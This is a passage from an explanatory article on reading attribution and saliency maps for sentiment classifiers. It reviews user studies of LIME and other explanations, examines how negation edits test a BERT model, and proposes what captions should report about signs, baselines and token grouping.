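The 32 participants, all undergraduates with some training in computing or statistics, worked with film reviews or income records. In one test, they studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output on new ones, then predicted again after seeing explanations of the 16 examples. In the other, they saw an input and the model's prediction for it, and predicted its output for an edited version, first without an explanation and then with one.

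Before seeing explanations, people were right 62.7% of the time for reviews and 70.7% for income records. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed after seeing them, with 95% margins of error. A prototype is a similar example from the training data, and a boundary explanation shows a series of edits that reverses the prediction.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records |
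|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (±9.6) | +11.3 (±8.8) |
| Anchor | +1.7 (±9.4) | +5.0 (±8.6) |
| Prototype | +3.7 (±9.7) | +1.7 (±10.1) |
| Boundary | −1.9 (±13.3) | +5.3 (±10.1) |
| All four combined | +3.8 (±11.1) | +0.3 (±10.3) |

Only LIME on income records had a clear benefit. For reviews, the margins of error are too wide to rule out a useful improvement, but there is no good evidence of one. The study didn't check sentences with negators separately. If single-word weights are as ambiguous for "not" as the earlier sections suggest, I would expect LIME to do worse on those sentences.

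Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. LIME had the highest average rating for reviews, 4.78 out of 7, although it improved the accuracy of participants' predictions by only one percentage point. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better with explanations they rated highly. Asking readers whether a map makes sense therefore can't replace testing whether it helps them predict the model's output.

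Newer studies often use a language model in place of the human reader, which is cheaper. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model read attributions put into words and predicted how another model would answer altered questions. Naming the most influential sentence helped more than naming individual tokens, and rewriting the explanation in more fluent prose helped very little. This somewhat supports scoring units larger than a word, but the task was question answering rather than sentiment analysis.

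*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanation in such tests. That would be easy with sentiment, since a capable model can recognize "not bad" as mild praise and guess the classifier's label without the map. A fair test would need sentences that the classifier gets wrong. It would also help to include people, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which runs the same kind of before-and-after test on human users and language models.

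### One edit and what it leaves untested

The safest way to use a saliency map is as a suggestion about which word to edit. Google's Language Interpretability Tool, now called the Learning Interpretability Tool, is free software for inspecting a model's predictions, viewing saliency maps and editing the text. In *The Language Interpretability Tool*, Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) used it to test how well a BERT classifier handles negation, and the classifier was right about all 56 film-review sentences that contained "not". *Exploring a Sentiment Classifier*, an undated online tutorial for the tool, reports 91% accuracy on 67 such sentences.

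The saliency map for the negative review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" marks "not" and "ultimate" as important, which suggests that the negative prediction depends on "not". When "not" is deleted, the classifier gives the review a strongly positive score, so the word was lowering the score.

The tutorial ends there, concluding that the model "handles negation correctly", but one edit can't show that. A model that only adds word scores, with +3 for "ultimate" and −3.5 for "not", would produce the same pattern, scoring the review −0.5 and the edited version +3. Tenney and colleagues made a second, much more informative edit. They replaced "ultimate" with "worst", and the model gave "It's not the worst depression-era gangster movie" a mildly positive score. An adding model would have scored this very low, because "not" and "worst" would both lower the score.

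Even so, the model may have learned "not the worst" as a stock phrase. A few more edits would take seconds:

| Edit | Question | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "not" | Does "not" lower the score here? | strongly positive |
| "not the worst" | Does the model reverse, or only subtract? | mildly positive |
| "not the clumsiest" | Does it also reverse less familiar phrases? | none |
| "by no means the ultimate" | Does another negator work the same way? | none |
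| "the ultimate depression-era gangster movie, not a musical" | Does it ignore a "not" that reverses nothing? | none |

The overall accuracy doesn't fill these gaps. A model can classify many sentences with "not" correctly using the rest of the sentence, as Barnes and colleagues found. At 91% accuracy on 67 sentences, the classifier got about six wrong, and those would have been a better place to look for problems with negation than a sentence it got right.

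### Maps without signs

Some maps mark only the most important words, without showing the sign of their scores. Huang and Chan (2026) give two sentiment examples in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They asked language models to label reviews "Positive" or "Negative" and marked the 10% of tokens that each of several attribution methods scored highest. In a positive review, their own method, Grad-ELLM, marked "engrossing" and "never boring". In a long negative one, it marked "very little positive", while other methods tended to mark "positive" alone or words close to it.

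"Very little positive" is a more helpful selection than "positive", which alone would make a negative prediction look like a mistake. An unsigned map like this one can't give "never" the wrong sign, but it also doesn't show that the model combined the words. A model that added separate scores for "never" and "boring" could have both among its top tokens.

Grad-ELLM also discards some information about direction before it draws the map. In each layer of the network, it calculates how much each token pushed the model towards the word it produced, and replaces any negative result with zero before combining the layers. Suppose a token contributes +0.2, −0.5 and −0.4 in three layers. Its total is −0.7, but Grad-ELLM would count only the +0.2. A negator that worked against the verdict overall, like the "n't" in "do n't waste your money", could therefore appear as support for it, or disappear from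 the map.

The 10% cut-off causes another problem for paraphrases. In a 20-token sentence, it marks only two tokens. That is enough for "never boring", but "by no means boring" needs four, so part of the negator would be left unmarked even if the model used it in exactly the same way. A reader comparing the two maps might think the model had stopped using the negation.

It is also uncertain how well the marks reflect the model. Huang and Chan tested faithfulness by randomly hiding words, using the attributions to set how likely each word was to be hidden. On one of their measures, where higher is better, Grad-ELLM scored 0.315 on single-sentence film reviews with one language model, and random attributions scored 0.312. With the other model, Grad-ELLM scored 0.431 and random attributions 0.466. Grad-ELLM did better on average across all their datasets, but the film-review results are a reason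 not to read much into two well-chosen examples. The study didn't test how people understand the maps.

An unsigned map is a reasonable way to show where to look. Its caption should state that the map is unsigned, since readers used to red and blue may take any mark to mean "positive".

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that report attributions. They offer it as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. Six items, adapted from theirs, matter most for a negator:

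| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Output explained | The class, and whether the score is a probability or in log-odds |
| Baseline or filler | What replaces a missing word, and the model's score when every word is missing |
| Token grouping | Whether "by no means" is one unit or three, and how the model splits "isn't" |
| Sign convention | Which colour raises the score, and whether the map hides signs or small values |
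| Noise | The number of samples or steps, and how much the negator's score varies between runs |
| Tested paraphrase | The wording, the model's score for it, and the negator's attribution and deletion effect in both versions |

The baseline is one of the most important details to include in the caption, because the reader can't interpret an attribution's sign without it. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which changing the integrated gradients baseline from zero to an average input reversed the sign of most features' attributions, even though the model and input stayed the same.

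Their list includes a more general measure of stability, and the paraphrase is my addition. It needs to pass the checks on meaning and score described earlier, or a change of sign will be hard to interpret. Their list also includes a useful sanity check, which is to randomise the model's weights and draw the map again. If "not" keeps the same negative score, that score can't reflect much of what the model learned.

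Here is a poor caption for a map of "This movie is by no means poor", using the invented scores from earlier:

> The model sees "by no means" as negative and "poor" as positive.

Someone who reads this will probably conclude that the model has misunderstood the sentence. A better caption for the same map would be:

> This map shows Shapley values for the log-odds of "positive". Blue words raise the score and orange words lower it. We treated "by no means" as one unit and deleted missing words. The empty text scores 0 and the full sentence scores +1. We calculated the values exactly from all 32 combinations of present and missing units; "by no means" gets −0.25 and "poor" gets +1.25. Deleting "by no means" lowers the score from +1 to −1, so the phrase supports the positive verdict even though it is orange. "This movie is not bad" also scores +1, and readers judged it equally favourable. In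 that sentence, "not" gets +1, and deleting it lowers the score to −2.

This is long for a caption, so the details of the calculation could go in a note. The sentence about deleting "by no means" should stay next to the map, because without it the orange colour will mislead most readers.
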